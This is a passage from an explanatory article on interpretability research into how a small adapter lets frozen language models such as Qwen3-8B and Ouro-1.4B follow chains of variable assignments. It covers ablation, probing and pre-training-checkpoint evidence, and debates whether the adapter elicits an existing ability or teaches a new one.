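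A head also needs some way to find a line several steps up the right chain. Jin and colleagues propose that each line collects the variable names of its ancestors through attention to its parent, and that the longer reads use those names to find earlier lines. With the adapter, probes decoded names from three to seven lines up, with accuracy falling from 41 to 14 percent as the distance grew (chance was 3 percent). In the frozen model, accuracy for names more than two lines up never exceeded 19 percent. The accuracies with the adapter are low for information that supports nearly perfect answers, so this part of the explanation is less certain than the relay.

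### Cutting links and removing heads

To test whether the relay needs these links, they blocked attention from each program line to its parent and measured accuracy on two-chain programs.

| Blocked attention | 6 lines | 8 lines | 12 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the parent line, layers 14 to 22 | 53 | 48 | 55 |
| To the corresponding line of the other chain | 99 | 93 | 90 |
| To the parent line, layers 23 to 29 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

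Blocking the parent in layers 14 to 22 reduced accuracy to chance. Blocking the other chain did much less damage, so disrupting attention can't by itself explain the drop. But any method of following a chain has to read the parent line at some point, because only that line shows where the variable's value comes from, so the drop would have occurred with many other algorithms too. The result for layers 23 to 29 is more informative because the program lines no longer depended on their parents there, which fits a relay that finishes at layer 22.

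Removing individual heads tests the attention scores more directly. On interleaved programs with sixteen lines per chain, removing the ten heads that attended most to the parent lowered choice accuracy from 89 to 53 percent, compared with 83 percent after removing ten random heads from the same layers. Removing eight heads that attended further up the chain lowered it to 65 percent, compared with 90 percent for eight random heads. Accuracy depended on both groups, which the attention scores had correctly identified.

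### Where the knowledge sits

These experiments locate the relay in layers 16 to 22, but the adapter could still supply most of what makes it work. Several further tests address this possibility.

Jin and colleagues found that chain identity was no easier to read from the adapter's eight write directions than from eight random ones. When they removed the write directions from later states, the probe's accuracy stayed near 95 percent. The information is therefore spread over the rest of the residual stream rather than kept in a private channel in those eight directions. These tests show only whether a probe can read chain identity, not whether later layers need anything else that the adapter wrote.

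The adapter also has to come early enough. Moving it from layer 20 to layer 21, with the same training, cut its reach from 20.5 to 5.2 lines, and a second seed gave 21.8 and 6.5. An adapter at layer 21 still has fifteen frozen layers to work with, only one fewer than at layer 20. At layer 20 it could start a relay that continued to at least layer 24, but at layer 21 attention stayed close to the parent line. If the adapter contained the algorithm, a difference of one layer shouldn't matter so much.

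Two other models had similar limits, between layers 12 and 15 in OLMo-3-7B and between layers 13 and 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. Before running the experiments on four held-out models, Jin and colleagues registered a rule that predicts the limit from patching in the frozen model. Its predictions were within tolerance for three of the four. But over all nine models, it was hardly more accurate than a rule they found afterwards, which places the limit at 48 percent of the model's depth.

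Looped models allow a cleaner separation between the adapter and the frozen layers. Ouro-1.4B runs each input through the same 24 layers four times. Jin and colleagues applied an adapter only in the first loop. The model's reach was 9.5 lines after the second loop, 21.5 after the third and roughly 25 after the fourth. The frozen model's reach after the fourth loop was only 2.5 lines. The adapted model therefore followed most of the chain in loops that had no adapter.

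They also repeated the training on earlier versions of OLMo-3-7B, saved during its pre-training. In each case the adapter was at layer 6.

| Pre-training tokens | Reach with adapter |
|---|---|
| 21 billion | 1.5 |
| 84 billion | 10.2 |
| 336 billion | 23.7 |

Frozen reach stayed below two lines throughout, so the change didn't show in the model's unaided answers. With its adapter, the earliest version could look up a single assignment 99 percent of the time but scored only 58.5 percent on chains of two. Pre-training therefore added something that the adapter needs to follow links and couldn't learn by itself. The best layer for the adapter also changed during pre-training, which makes the exact numbers hard to compare. But reach grew at layer 12 as well, from 3.3 to 8.2 lines between the last two versions and then to 21.5 in the finished model.

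Jin and colleagues conclude that the frozen layers perform the computation and the adapter triggers it. They recommend that evaluations distinguish what a model does by default from what it can do after a specified intervention.

### What a sceptic could still say

The frozen layers carry the relay, but this doesn't show that pre-training stored it there. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of two-layer transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the token and position embeddings and the output layer. The models still reached 100 percent accuracy on a task much like looking up one variable, in which they had to find an earlier marker and return the value after it.

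The OLMo results partly answer this objection, because the same adapter training failed on the version with the least pre-training. Training the module in a Qwen3-8B with random weights would be a further control. But pre-training could be necessary without having taught the model the relay. It may have produced only some of the parts, such as heads that read parent lines and heads that match names, which the adapter's training then combined into a method the model had never used before. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) found that a transformer trained from scratch on similar programs first adopted a shallow rule that favored early assignments and only later learned to follow chains systematically.

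Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that accuracy can't distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one. They instead measure how much predictive information training adds:

EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half the gain from full fine-tuning.

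Jin and colleagues don't report this measure, and the size of their adapter doesn't show whether the ability already existed. Once the model knows the answer format, choosing between two nouns takes about one bit, so the 19,200 training programs supplied very roughly 19,200 bits about which chain to follow. A simple algorithm could fit into far fewer. Ouro provides better evidence that the ability already existed. Adding one fixed vector to every token's state, with only 2,049 trained parameters, raised its reach from 2.5 to 7.1 lines after four loops, and a fixed vector can't compute anything from the program. But the full adapter reached 26.7 lines, so most of the improvement required an edit that depends on the token.

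What the adapter writes is also unclear. Jin and colleagues say they haven't identified the directions that start the relay or the smallest rank that would work. They found that an adapter trained and applied only on the program lines did as well as one applied everywhere, while one restricted to the query added just two to four lines. The adapter therefore has to change how the model processes the assignments.

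The programs are also much simpler than real code, where variables change value, functions have their own scopes and a line may combine several variables. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained separate adapters on MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several paragraphs. An adapter at layer 6 raised Qwen3-8B's share of exact answers from 52.9 to 64.3 percent, and one at layer 30 lowered it slightly. These results support the finding that early placement matters, but the researchers didn't look for a relay on those questions.

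### The probe alone and the attention maps alone

Someone who had probed the model only at layer 14 or 15 would have concluded that the adapter did nothing, because the same lines were readable with and without it. Someone who had probed every layer would have seen chain identity spreading through the program from layer 16, and would naturally have concluded that the adapter taught the model to track variables. They would have had no sign from the probing curves that the same adapter fails at layer 21, that later loops can continue the relay without it, or that its success depends on how long the model was pre-trained.

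On the interleaved programs, removing the ten heads that read the parent line lowered the score by 30 points more than removing random heads, compared with 25 points for the eight heads that read further up the chain. A reader of the attention maps could easily have overlooked the parent-reading heads, because they already attended to the parent line before the adapter was added, and the heads that began to attend several lines up changed most. In Ouro, the frozen model's three strongest parent-reading heads didn't take over the longer reads either, but removing them cut the adapted model's reach after four loops to 13.7 lines, compared with a median of 24 for twenty random sets of heads.
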